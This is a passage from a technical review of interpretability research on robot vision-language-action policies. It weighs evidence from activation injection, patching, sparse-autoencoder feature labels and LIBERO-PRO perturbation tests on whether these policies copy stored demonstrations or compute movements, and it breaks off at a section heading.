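They made one comparison that is relevant to the retrieval key. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. In GR00T, reversing the directions barely changed this pattern, even though it had some of the largest effects on the loss. This could mean that "left" and "right" have nearly the same representation, in which case a lookup by plain distance would often confuse them. But CKA would also stay high if reversing the direction shifted every activation by the same large amount. Measuring the distance between each clean activation and its corrupted counterpart would show which explanation is right.

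### Injecting the activations of another task

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes a much larger intervention, which lasts for a whole rollout. The researchers recorded a policy's activations during task A, then ran the policy in the scene of task B and replaced its activations, step by step, with the recorded ones. In π0.5, they replaced the outputs of the action expert's last two layers (16 and 17, numbered from 0) at every action position.

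The policy completed task B in only 2.6% of 1,968 injected episodes. To find out whether it was performing task A instead, the researchers compared the direction of its actions with normal rollouts of both tasks:

$$\Delta=\cos(a^{\text{inj}},a^{A})-\cos(a^{\text{inj}},a^{B})$$

The cosine is 1 for two actions in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. An episode follows A if $\Delta$ is above 0.05 and B if it is below −0.05. Otherwise it is a tie. The *override rate* is the percentage of non-tied episodes that follow A. If 40 of 100 episodes follow A, none follows B and 60 are ties, the override rate is 100%.

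The table gives the override rate for five models, and the percentage of cases with $\Delta$ above zero when the researchers kept the ties:

| Model | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 52.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 |

The tie band makes almost no difference for π0.5, but a great deal for X-VLA. Part of the difference for X-VLA and GR00T arises because their second figures use the hand's velocity instead of the action vectors. (With action vectors and ties included, X-VLA's rate is 39.5%.) SmolVLA's 52.1% comes from a classifier with no tie band and averages two interventions, injection into the action expert (78.6%) and injection into the backbone (25.6%). GR00T's rate ranged from 85.6% on the Goal suite to 33.3% on Long.

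The researchers conclude that the policy has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to fixed places in the workspace. In their account, the visual scene selects a movement and the action expert executes it. This is close to the copying claim, and π0.5's 99.6% looks like strong support for it.

### Why the injected movement follows almost by construction

After layer 17, only the final output step remains. If the researchers replace that layer's output at every action position and denoising step, the network predicts the velocities it predicted during task A, whatever the cameras now show. Those velocities add up to A's action minus A's starting noise, so the policy ends at

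$$x_1^{\text{inj}}=x_0^{B}+\big(a^{A}-x_0^{A}\big)=a^{A}+\big(x_0^{B}-x_0^{A}\big)$$

If the task A run started from noise of −1 and ended at an action of 0.6, an injected run that starts from −1 also ends at 0.6, but one that starts from 0.5 ends at 2.1.

An appendix to the paper gives the same formula and confirms it in simulation. With A's starting noise, the injected policy reproduced A's action exactly. The errors were 2.18 and 3.73 for two fresh draws of noise, compared with a length of only 1.03 for the action itself. The main simulated experiments used fresh noise, which may be why the actions in one full-strength test had an average cosine of only 0.55 with those of task A, even though every episode counted as following A.

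A policy could learn a perfect rule for reaching towards a cup in any position. If a researcher recorded its last-layer activations with the cup on the left and injected them with the cup on the right, the arm would go left, just as it would if the policy had stored a fixed movement to the left. The 99.6% figure is therefore compatible with both retrieval and learned computation.

### What the controls rule out

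To check whether any large disturbance would push the policy into some familiar movement, the researchers injected random vectors of the same length as the recorded activations. The policy then moved more like A than B in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. So the content of the injected activations matters, but that also follows from the formula.

They also fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations to see whether a lack of data caused the effect. All 54 injected episodes followed A at every size, compared with 1 of 54 without injection. They take this as a sign that the policy ties movements to coordinates regardless of the number of demonstrations. But overwriting the last layer would replay the recorded movement at any dataset size, so this result isn't evidence of how the policy normally chooses its movement.

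When A's recorded steps were shuffled, 87.0% of episodes on one checkpoint still followed A, compared with 100% in the original order. On the three checkpoints from the data-size test, 70% to 83% did. The override rate therefore mostly reflects the general direction of movement. A stricter comparison used *dynamic time warping*, which matches the shapes of two paths even if the robot moves along them at different speeds. By this measure, the injected path was closer to A's in 90.7% of episodes on Goal, but in only 45.8% on Long. The researchers attribute the lower figure to injected rollouts that ended early.

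Another control varied the strength of the injection. The researchers mixed the current activations with the recorded ones, giving the recorded ones a weight $\alpha$:

| Weight α | Episodes that follow A | Task B completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

An equal mixture follows A almost every time, probably because the mixing happens twice, once in each layer. If layer 17 passes on most of what it receives, A's share of the final output is roughly $1-(1-\alpha)^2$, or 44% at $\alpha=0.25$ and 75% at $\alpha=0.5$. The policy switches at about the point where A's share becomes the larger one, as we would expect from simply mixing two velocities.

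Injecting into an earlier layer could avoid the problem, provided the later layers can still use the current scene. The experiments on OpenVLA-OFT included injections from the first layer to the last, but they replaced each layer's full output, and this model processes images, instruction and actions in a single stack. If the replacement covers every position, no information about the current scene remains, even after an injection into the first layer.

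In another experiment on π0.5, which injected into the whole backbone, task B's success rate on Goal was 0.4%, but it was already 0.0% when the policy received the other task's instruction without any injection. We can't tell from these success rates where the arm went.

SmolVLA comes closer to a fair test because the current scene could still influence the movement. Because of how its code runs, the researchers could replace only part of what each layer adds, and information from earlier layers still passed through. The action expert's override rate was 78.6%, so the recorded activations evidently have a strong effect even without complete replacement. This rate can't be reliably compared with π0.5's because the classifiers were different.

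A final experiment replaced only the 20 of 1,024 numbers in π0.5's layer 17 that best distinguished the goals of different tasks. Task B still succeeded in every rollout on three of five task pairs and in 67% on a fourth. The researchers see this as evidence that the layer represents the goal separately from the movement. Yet replacing 15 numbers associated with the hand's movement had a similarly small effect. A simpler explanation is that neither small set matters much by itself.

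### The test on a real arm

The researchers repeated the injection on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 76.2% of ordinary trials. They tested the injection on two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. This time, they also reused the starting noise from the recorded run.

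| Condition | Stacks blocks when told to move the toy | Moves the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failures with recorded activations, the arm first reached for the toy but then failed to grasp it.

Next, they moved the target object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm with injected activations went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on air. When they swapped the positions of two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. With the last layer replaced and the noise matched, the arm was receiving the recorded commands, and the cameras could not have changed its course, so these results are not direct evidence of a fixed-coordinate program.

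Without injection, the same policy went to the displaced object. This result is more informative because the policy was free to use its camera images, and a program tied to fixed coordinates would have sent the arm to the old position. The paper attributes the fixed coordinates to the injected program, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the policy's own movements are tied to fixed coordinates.

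The result doesn't fully rule out copying. Each task had an average of 48 demonstrations, so one of them may have had the object close to its new position, and the policy could have copied that demonstration. After the injected sequence ended and the policy was in control again, the arm also went through fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions, which does look like copying. But the injected sequence had left the arm in an unusual situation, and the objects that had not been moved were presumably still in their usual places.

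The stronger evidence for fixed positions comes from ordinary rollouts with the objects moved. On LIBERO-PRO, for example, π0.5's success rate fell from over 90% to between 8% and 38%.

### Choosing the task in the backbone

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also proposes that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement. In SmolVLA, injecting activations into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the backbone tended to make it stall. This fits the proposal, but the expert is closer to the output, so we would expect an injection there to transfer more of the recorded movement even if the proposal were wrong.

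A second experiment tests the backbone's role without replaying any actions. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited the backbone's activations at the instruction positions. The images and the rest of the network were free to respond as usual. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the chosen task this often:

| Input or edit | Successes out of 150 |
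|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 |
| Filler, average activations from the true instruction | 137 |
| Filler, one direction added at backbone layer 2 | 113 |
| Filler, random direction of the same length | 6 |
| Filler, edit taken from another task | 2 |

A single direction in an early layer can therefore produce most of the instruction's effect. Similar edits restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone pathway. The edit that worked differed between models. In SmolVLA, for example, one averaged direction never worked, but restoring the activations at each position did.

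This is good evidence that the backbone selects the task. But each edit came from rollouts in the same scene, with the objects in the same places, so a policy that used the task as part of a retrieval key and then copied a demonstration could also succeed.

The instruction matters more than an earlier version of the paper suggested. That version reported 80.0% success for π0.5 on Goal with an empty prompt and concluded that the model ignored prompt changes. In the latest version, success falls from 92.6% to 5.8% on Goal and from 91.0% to 31.6% on Object. Wulff and Cangelosi describe their findings as agreeing with this work, but they cite the March version, which reported that the policies depended almost entirely on vision.

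Even so, π0.5 may use the instruction more as a label for a task than as a sentence to interpret. When instructed *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts.

### Patching before the network has chosen a place

A fairer test of fixed coordinates would change which object the policy targets and leave it to locate that object in the current scene. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* with the VLAs π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. They photographed 13 pairs of household objects on a table, each pair twice, with the objects' positions swapped. They then copied activations between runs at selected tokens and layers of the backbone, using the same starting noise in both runs.

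Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. Normally the arm goes left. What happens after a patch depends on the run it comes from and on the information it carries:

| Run that supplies the activations | Patch carries the layout | Patch carries the requested object | Patch carries the target position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana requested, positions exchanged | Right | Right | Left |
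| Banana requested, same positions | Left | Right | Right |
| Apple requested, positions exchanged | Right | Left | Right |

The first row is the most useful for testing a fixed-coordinate program. The banana is on the left in the run that supplies the activations, but on the right in the current scene. If the word "banana" carried a stored movement, the arm would go left. Instead, patching the noun in the early layers redirected the reach to the right, where the banana was now. This happened in all three models.

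Image tokens carried the layout in early layers, and the target position appeared in later layers. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, it appeared at text tokens, even though the text is the same wherever the apple stands. In π0.5, it also appeared at image tokens, because they can attend to the instruction in that model. The backbone had combined the requested object with the layout to compute where the arm should go.

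Swann and colleagues then patched what the action expert receives from the backbone. In the first row's comparison, where the target position is the same in both runs, this shifted the reach at most 2.2% of the way to the other object. In the other two comparisons, the effect was large and concentrated in one to three layers (14 to 16 in π0.5). These results match the pattern for the target position. A version of π0.5 that could read the backbone only at those layers completed 67 of 100 real-robot trials, compared with 64 for the original, so the layers evidently supply enough information for whole tasks as well as the first reach.

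This helps explain the 50 trials on the UR10e. By layers 16 and 17, the action expert has probably already received the target position. Replacing their outputs replaces a position that the network has already worked out, along with the movement towards it. The late activations can therefore specify a fixed place even in a policy that finds the object anew in every scene. (The two groups used differently fine-tuned versions of π0.5, so the layers may not correspond exactly.)

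One result in the earlier paper seems to conflict with this. Changing the object's name in LIBERO instructions didn't significantly change the final position of π0.5's hand. That checkpoint may have learned from LIBERO to infer the target from the scene, whereas Swann and colleagues always used scenes with two objects that the instruction could refer to.

They patched only at the beginning of a task, with two possible target positions, so their evidence covers the choice of where to reach but not the grasp. The main measure also records only movement between the two reaches, so a patched arm could land slightly short of the banana and still appear to have chosen it.

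### What each account can explain

The results of the noun patches are hard to reconcile with a lookup that matches the whole scene to a demonstration and replays its movement regardless of where the requested object is. To explain them, retrieval would need a key that combines the instruction with the image to represent the requested object's position. The action expert could then look up a recorded reach to a similar position.

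On the learned-computation account, the network works out the same position and then computes a reach to it. Swann and colleagues say the representation could be an explicit coordinate or a plan for a particular movement, which leaves this last step open. With only two possible targets, copying and computing would both send the arm to the correct side.

More target positions would make their experiment a better test. In the two-cup example, a researcher could record runs with the cup at every centimetre from 0 to 14 and patch the target position from each into the same run. As the patched position changes, the reach should jump from 0 to 10 cm if the action expert copies, and continue past 10 cm only if it uses a rule. Patching at layer 17 would reproduce each recorded reach in either case, so the researcher would have to patch the backbone's output instead, so that the action expert still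 turns the position into a movement.

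## Sorting internal features into memorised and general ones

The activation a researcher patches at one layer mixes many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits it into separate features, and researchers can then check which demonstrations each feature responds to. In the backbone of a π0.5 policy fine-tuned on LIBERO, one study labelled about 97% of the features as memorised. This gives only limited support to the retrieval account, because the figure depends heavily on the labelling method and a policy could use memorised and general features alike for retrieval or for computation.

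### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active parts. If $x$ is an activation vector, after centring and rescaling, a common version computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x,\,k)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative numbers to zero. Each number in $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature adds to the activation. Training leaves the robot policy unchanged and minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat x$, plus a small term that brings unused features back into use.

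This objective doesn't refer to objects, grasps or demonstrations, so researchers interpret a feature afterwards by looking at the moments when it is most active.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on OpenVLA and on two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID, a large collection of real-robot recordings. (The noun-patching study by Swann, Papillon and colleagues is a separate paper.) For each moment in an episode, they averaged the activations of all tokens into one vector. In π0.5's backbone this vector has 2,048 numbers, and the SAE rebuilt it using 100 of its 2,048 features. They inspected 120 randomly chosen features from the two models and could interpret 95 of them.

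### Four measures and a classifier

To sort thousands of features, Swann and colleagues use four measures of when a feature is active:

| Measure | Definition | Suggests a general feature if |
|---|---|---|
| Episode coverage, $c$ | Share of episodes in which the feature is ever active | High |
| Onset count, $o$ | How often it switches on in an episode, averaged over episodes where it is active | Above 1 |
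| Relative run length, $r$ | Average length of one active stretch, as a share of the episode | Short |
| Activation size, $a$ | How strongly it is active | Large |

A feature for closing the gripper might switch on in 80% of episodes, twice in each, for 5 of 100 steps each time. Its coverage is 0.8, its onset count is 2 and its run length is 0.05. A feature that stays on throughout one episode with an unusual tablecloth, and stays off in 99 others, has a coverage of 0.01, an onset count of 1 and a run length of 1.

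The researchers labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand for each dataset, leaving out ambiguous ones, and fitted a logistic classifier. For LIBERO it is

$$P(\text{general})=\sigma(-4.20+1.89\,o+1.80\,c+0.52\,a-0.36\,r)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. With an activation size of 0.04, the gripper feature gets 0.74 and the tablecloth feature 0.07.

In cross-validation, the classifier correctly classified all 30 hand-labelled LIBERO features. But the people who labelled them had looked at several of the measures the classifier uses, so the result shows only that the formula reproduces their criteria on clear cases. It does not show that those criteria detect memorisation.

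### Shares of memorised features

| Model and data | Layers | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | Backbone layer 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 98.4% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | Four backbone layers | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | Backbone layer 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 94.9% |
| π0.5, DROID | Four backbone layers | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | Five layers | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

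Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied datasets produce more general features. They recommend comparing the shares of memorised and general features between models instead of taking any one share at face value.

The SAE paper doesn't cite *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, which introduced the Action Lookup Table, although Mac Schwager is an author of both. It is therefore unclear whether a "memorised" feature is supposed to be part of a lookup. The table of shares covers only the backbone and OpenVLA, not π0.5's action expert.

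Layer 17, one of the four backbone layers in the π0.5 averages, can't influence the robot. When the researchers added SAE directions to its output, the hand's movement didn't change at all. For the OpenVLA row, the paper says in one place that the checkpoint was fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, and in another that LIBERO-Goal matches its fine-tuning data. If the first statement is correct, the model was never fine-tuned on the episodes that its features have supposedly memorised.

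### What the classifier gets wrong

Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably misses some general features. One LIBERO feature is active at the start of 73% of episodes, whatever the task, and seems to represent the arm's home position. It switches on once per episode, so the formula gives it a probability of only 0.27 and the classifier labels it memorised. The classifier also labels a DROID feature for grasping lids as memorised, although that feature is active in 116 of the 135 episodes with "lid" in the instruction and responds to metal, glass and paper lids.

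The LIBERO formula has a more general version of this problem. A feature that switched on once in every episode would score at most about 0.38, at the small activation size used above. A feature that switched on three times in one episode and never in any other would score about 0.81. The formula would label the first feature memorised and the second general, which is the reverse of what those words mean.

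The comparison between datasets is also shaky, because DROID has its own classifier, which gives coverage more weight. The researchers' reason is that high coverage means more in a varied dataset. But putting the home-position feature's numbers into the DROID formula raises its probability from 0.27 to 0.64 and changes its label to general. Part of the increase from 2.6% to 10.8% general features could therefore come from the change of formula. Applying both formulas to both datasets would show how much.

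Sampling could bias the DROID result in the opposite direction. The policy trained on about 75,000 episodes, but the researchers measured coverage on 2,000, so a feature active in one sampled episode might be active in about 37 episodes of the full set.

The paper also compares training checkpoints on DROID. The features' median probability of being general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 in a model trained with knowledge insulation, a method meant to preserve the backbone's general abilities. These differences are small, and the paper says they only weakly support using the measures to track generalisation during training.

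### The same labels in world-action models

*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) extended the memorised and general labels to seven policies, including four world-action models, which learn to predict future observations as well as actions. It divided the general features into *reactive* ones, which follow the current phase of the task, and *predictive* ones, which carry information about later states or actions. Three further measures, including how well a feature predicts future actions, helped separate the two.

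The table gives the percentage of active features labelled as memorised. "Scene" refers to activations that encode the current observation, and "action" refers to activations in the part of the model that generates actions. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

| Policy | LIBERO, scene | LIBERO, action | RoboTwin, scene | RoboTwin, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 67.4 | 52.3 | – | – |
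| π0.5 | 64.1 | 44.4 | 95.5 | 19.6 |
| X-VLA | 99.4 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Cosmos Policy (world-action) | 83.7 | 84.9 | – | – |
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | 10.3 | 30.1 | 70.3 | 59.0 |
| FastWAM (world-action) | 25.2 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 62.3 |
| VLA-JEPA (world-action) | 76.0 | 2.2 | – | – |

In all three VLAs, the action features look less memorised than the scene features. This is the most direct measurement available for an action expert, and it doesn't suggest that the expert consists mainly of episode-specific entries. But π0.5's 44.4% comes from only 242 active features, because 88% of the features in that SAE were never active. Mai and colleagues also took activations at or near the last layers, where a feature may describe the movement itself, whether the network retrieved it or computed it.

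The two studies found shares of 97% and 64% for π0.5's backbone on LIBERO, but they used different layers, hand labels and categories. Mai and colleagues also measured coverage over the policy's own rollouts instead of the training demonstrations, so a feature active in only one of their episodes doesn't necessarily correspond to a training demonstration.

The shares don't track performance either. Cosmos Policy had the highest share of memorised action features and succeeded in 98.0% of LIBERO rollouts. On RoboTwin, π0.5's action features looked mostly general, yet the policy succeeded in only 44.3% of rollouts. In 95% of its failures, the robot barely moved. A feature that is active whenever the arm stalls would appear in many episodes, so it could be classified as general.

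One input to the labels, *horizon stability*, also looks wrong. It is the probability that an active feature is still active a few steps later, so it can't exceed 1, but its reported average on LIBERO is 23.3 for FastWAM and 27.6 for X-VLA. The classifier gives this measure little weight, so the effect on the labels may be small. Mai and colleagues describe the labels as weak and their links to behaviour as associations, because they didn't change any features during a rollout.

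### Steering the robot with a feature

Swann and colleagues boosted features by adding a feature's direction to every token in layer 5 of π0.5's backbone during LIBERO rollouts. One of the general features is normally active when the gripper is above an object, just before a grasp. With this feature boosted, the arm went to the right object in three tasks but hovered over it instead of picking it up. Boosting a transport feature made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the goal. In one task, it ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

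These features clearly influence the movement, but retrieval could explain both results. If "just before a grasp" is part of the retrieval key, boosting it should retrieve frames from just before a grasp, and boosting the transport feature should retrieve frames of the arm carrying something. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* raises a related objection. During training, an object and its location vary together, so steering one feature can't show whether the policy is acting on the object or replaying a path to where the object was in training. Repeating the hovering test with the object somewhere new would help distinguish the two.

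The researchers also steered memorised features. Sometimes the arm moved in a particular direction, and sometimes it seemed to reproduce a memorised behaviour. We would expect the second outcome from a stored key, but the paper gives no numbers for it and no measured comparison with the recordings.

### Removing single features

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, select features using the robot's movement instead of hand labels. Their software finds turning points in the path of the hand and groups similar ones into events, such as a grasp or a release. It then ranks features by how sharply their activity changes at these events. To test a feature, they scale its strength $z_i$ by a factor $\alpha$ and leave the rest of the activation $h$ alone:

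$$h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,z_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $\alpha=0$ removes the feature. The table gives average success on LIBERO, in percent, after removing one feature at a time:

| Layer | No change | Event-related feature | Feature with high average activity | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, backbone layer 5 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 96.3 |
| π0.5, backbone layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
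| π0.5, action expert layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5, action expert layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |

Removing a single highly ranked feature from the action expert usually stops the policy from working, while removing a single backbone feature has little effect. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the action expert is broadly sensitive, not as evidence that each feature controls a particular event.

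They also chose features from an event in one task and removed them while the robot did a different task. Success fell by nearly the same amount in both tasks, so these features are probably shared. But the ranking was likely to find shared features anyway, because it ignores events that occur in fewer than half of a task's rollouts.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations. The researchers suggest that several features represent the same concept. In most layers of π0.5's action expert, however, removing a feature lowered success by 50 points or more in at least 40% of the tested combinations, which agrees with the collapse that Jin and colleagues saw.

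Removing a feature can also have no effect because the feature was inactive ($z_i=0$ in the formula above). An episode-specific feature is inactive in almost every rollout, so it will look unimportant unless the researcher tests it in a scene that activates it.

### What averaging over tokens removes

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also tested whether an SAE keeps the information the policy needs, by replacing the policy's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and letting the robot continue. With an SAE that handled each action token separately, π0.5 succeeded in 81% of rollouts. When the SAE used the average over the action tokens, success fell to 3%, even though the reconstruction still explained more than 95% of the variance in its input. An average over the whole chunk can't preserve the differences between approaching an object, grasping it and finishing the task.

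OpenVLA-OFT fell from 80% to 7% in the same test, but SmolVLA stayed at about 67%, and X-VLA rose from 51% to 80%. The result also depends on how the researchers put the reconstruction back, since averaging no longer caused a collapse in OpenVLA-OFT when they kept the part of the activation that the SAE couldn't explain.

Swann and colleagues averaged over tokens for their main results, including the hundreds of image tokens in the backbone. Averaging over a whole image may preserve information about the scene better than information about the cup's position, which could inflate the share of episode-specific features. But averaging probably isn't the whole explanation, because when they gave each word its own vector and each camera image one averaged vector, they found signs of generality in fewer than ten features per layer.

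### Why the label doesn't identify the mechanism

An episode-specific feature could be a stored key that retrieves one recording, or a detailed description of something that the dataset contains only once. One DROID feature is most active when the robot grasps chess pieces in a particular office, but it also responds, more weakly, to chessboards elsewhere. If the dataset had contained no other chessboards, the same feature would have looked memorised.

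A general feature has the opposite ambiguity, because it could also support retrieval. A "gripper closing" feature, for example, would be a useful part of a retrieval key because it helps to find the right moment within a demonstration. Swann and colleagues caution on their project page that an SAE feature is not guaranteed to correspond to a single concept.

Counting memorised and general features can't establish whether a policy retrieves its actions or computes them. Suppose the k-NN policy and the trained network in Pari and colleagues' door-opening experiment received exactly the same image representation. An SAE trained on that representation would give the same shares of memorised and general features for both policies, although only the k-NN policy retrieves by construction.

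For the same reason, it is too early to build the runtime monitor that Swann and colleagues propose, which would warn an operator when a policy relies on a memorised trajectory. An unusual tablecloth might trigger the warning even when the policy is computing a good reach.

### Interventions that could decide

A better test would switch on an episode-specific feature in the wrong scene. Suppose two demonstrations have the cup in the same place, but one demonstrator reached in a high arc over a red tablecloth and the other in a low arc over a blue one. A researcher finds a backbone feature that is active only in the red episode and boosts it while the robot reaches over the blue tablecloth. If the feature helps to retrieve a recording, the arm should switch to the high arc. If the feature only describes the tablecloth, and the policy computes its reach from the cup's position, the path should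 hardly change. The researcher would need to compare the result with both recordings and with the effect of an equally large edit in a random direction. They should also make the edit before the action expert, because a feature near the output could encode the high arc itself, as in the injection experiments on π0.5.

A second test would remove all the episode-specific features active in a scene and, in a separate run, general features with the same total size. If the policy copies recordings, removing the first group should make it lose the one it is following or switch to another. The test removes features in groups because single backbone features have so little effect. Jin and colleagues removed 16 random backbone features at once, without separating memorised features from general ones. Success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97.8% to 8.0% at layer 0, but only from 96.8% to 96.0% at layer 16.

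To test a general feature, the researcher could create a combination that no demonstration contains, such as activating the transport feature while the gripper is empty and the basket is in a new place. A policy that copies should repeat a demonstrated carrying movement to an old basket position, while one that uses a rule should go to the basket's current position. Swann and colleagues ran half of this experiment in their transport test, but they compared the steered movements with unsteered rollouts, not with the demonstrations.

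Jin and colleagues came closest to varying a movement by degrees. When they amplified single features in layer 5 of π0.5's action expert by 50%, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in another, with no failures in 50 trials. A lift higher than any in the demonstrations would show that the network can produce movements outside the recorded range, but not that the unedited policy computes its lifts by a rule, because changing the activations of a network that copies could also distort the copied movement.

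None of the four SAE studies reports the tablecloth test, or a comparison between removing memorised features and removing general ones.

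## Choosing tests on which the accounts disagree

Researchers can also test a policy without editing its activations by choosing scenes and training sets where copying, neighbour mixing and an extrapolating rule would produce different movements. In many published tests, at least two of the three would produce the same movement.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table describes the action chunk each hypothesis predicts if every demonstration is a reach to one object and a mixing policy averages its neighbours.

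| Test | Copying the nearest chunk | Mixing neighbours under a learned key | Extrapolating rule | Predictions that coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object midway between demonstrations | Recorded movement to one side | Movement in between | Movement to the object | Mixing and rule |
| Object beyond the demonstrated range | Recorded movement to the edge | Movement to the edge or just short of it | Movement to the object | Copying and mixing |
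| Image and arm pose from different demonstrations | One recording, unchanged | Blend of recordings | Movement from the actual pose to the visible object | Copying and mixing, if one input dominates the key |
| Nearest demonstrations removed, policy retrained | Next-nearest recording | Shift towards the remaining neighbours | Little change, if the remaining data determine the rule | Mixing and rule, in the middle of the range |
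| Many noise seeds, one observation | Exact recordings, several of them near a switching point | One group between recordings | One group around the computed movement | Mixing and rule; all three away from switching points |
| More and denser demonstrations | Error shrinks with the gaps | Error shrinks faster | Little gain once the rule is learned | All three where data are dense |

A policy that reaches correctly between demonstrated positions but stops at the edge of the demonstrated area is either mixing neighbours or using a rule that holds only inside it. Pan and colleagues found that actions generated with many noise seeds formed single groups, which is compatible with all three hypotheses.

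The predictions apply to single chunks because a policy that repeatedly copies recorded chunks can reach further than any one recording. Suppose the longest recorded reach is 10 cm, the cup is 14 cm away, and the policy outputs relative movements. The policy copies the 10 cm reach, after which the wrist camera shows the cup 4 cm ahead. This view matches a frame from late in some demonstration, so the policy copies the last 4 cm from there. The rollout succeeds even though the policy copied every chunk.

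A researcher can make the image and the arm's pose disagree by putting the cup on the left and the arm halfway along a recorded reach to the right. All the readings are accurate, and only their combination is new. The policy again has to output relative movements, because if it output absolute positions, copying a recorded reach to the left would also bring the arm to the cup.

### Moved and swapped objects in LIBERO-PRO

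In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the LIBERO tasks to test whether VLAs had memorised them. They changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings, and ran 50 rollouts per task. When they changed the positions, OpenVLA and π0 failed in every suite, while π0.5 still succeeded in some rollouts.

Zhou and colleagues also describe individual rollouts in which the instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with a string of meaningless letters, the robot moved in nearly the same way. They attribute this to rote memorisation of action sequences, though they also write, more cautiously, of shortcuts such as relying on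 typical object positions.

The training scenes make such shortcuts easy to learn. *ManipScope* (2026) reports that LIBERO-Object places each object within a 5 cm square, and that the target occupies one of only two positions across all ten tasks. In most Spatial and Goal tasks, the squares are 2 cm wide. A network can therefore learn a computed rule that maps an object's name to a position, such as "salad dressing" to one particular spot, and the training data contain no counterexamples.

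*RageVLA* (2026) points out that LIBERO-PRO contains two position tests. In the *swap* test, two to four objects exchange places. In the *graded shift* test, available only for LIBERO-Object, the target moves along one axis of the table in five steps, from 0.1 to 0.5 units. The public leaderboard includes only the swap test. Zhou and colleagues tested models with increasing displacement and found that the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 0.2 units, and that of π0.5 beyond roughly 0.4.

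*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) lists swap results by suite, including those for its own policy, VPP2. These are success rates in percent:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 20 | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| VPP2 | 54 | 58 | 37 | 20 |

A policy trained on the LIBERO demonstrations doesn't have to fail this test. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) trained a reasoning model on LIBERO alone, and it succeeded in 57.5% of swapped scenes, compared with an average of 20.8% for π0.5. With restyled objects, π0.5 did better, with 96.0% against 60.2%. *PREM* (2026) added a memory to π0.5 and raised its success rate under changed positions from 25.7% to 43.1%. But in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy scored 0% on five swap tasks both before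 and after reinforcement learning.

The copying claim predicts where the arm will go, but these success rates don't measure that. A swap also puts another object in the target's old place, so a robot that goes there may have misunderstood the instruction or failed to find the target's new position. *ManipScope* makes the same criticism.

### Where the arm goes after a change

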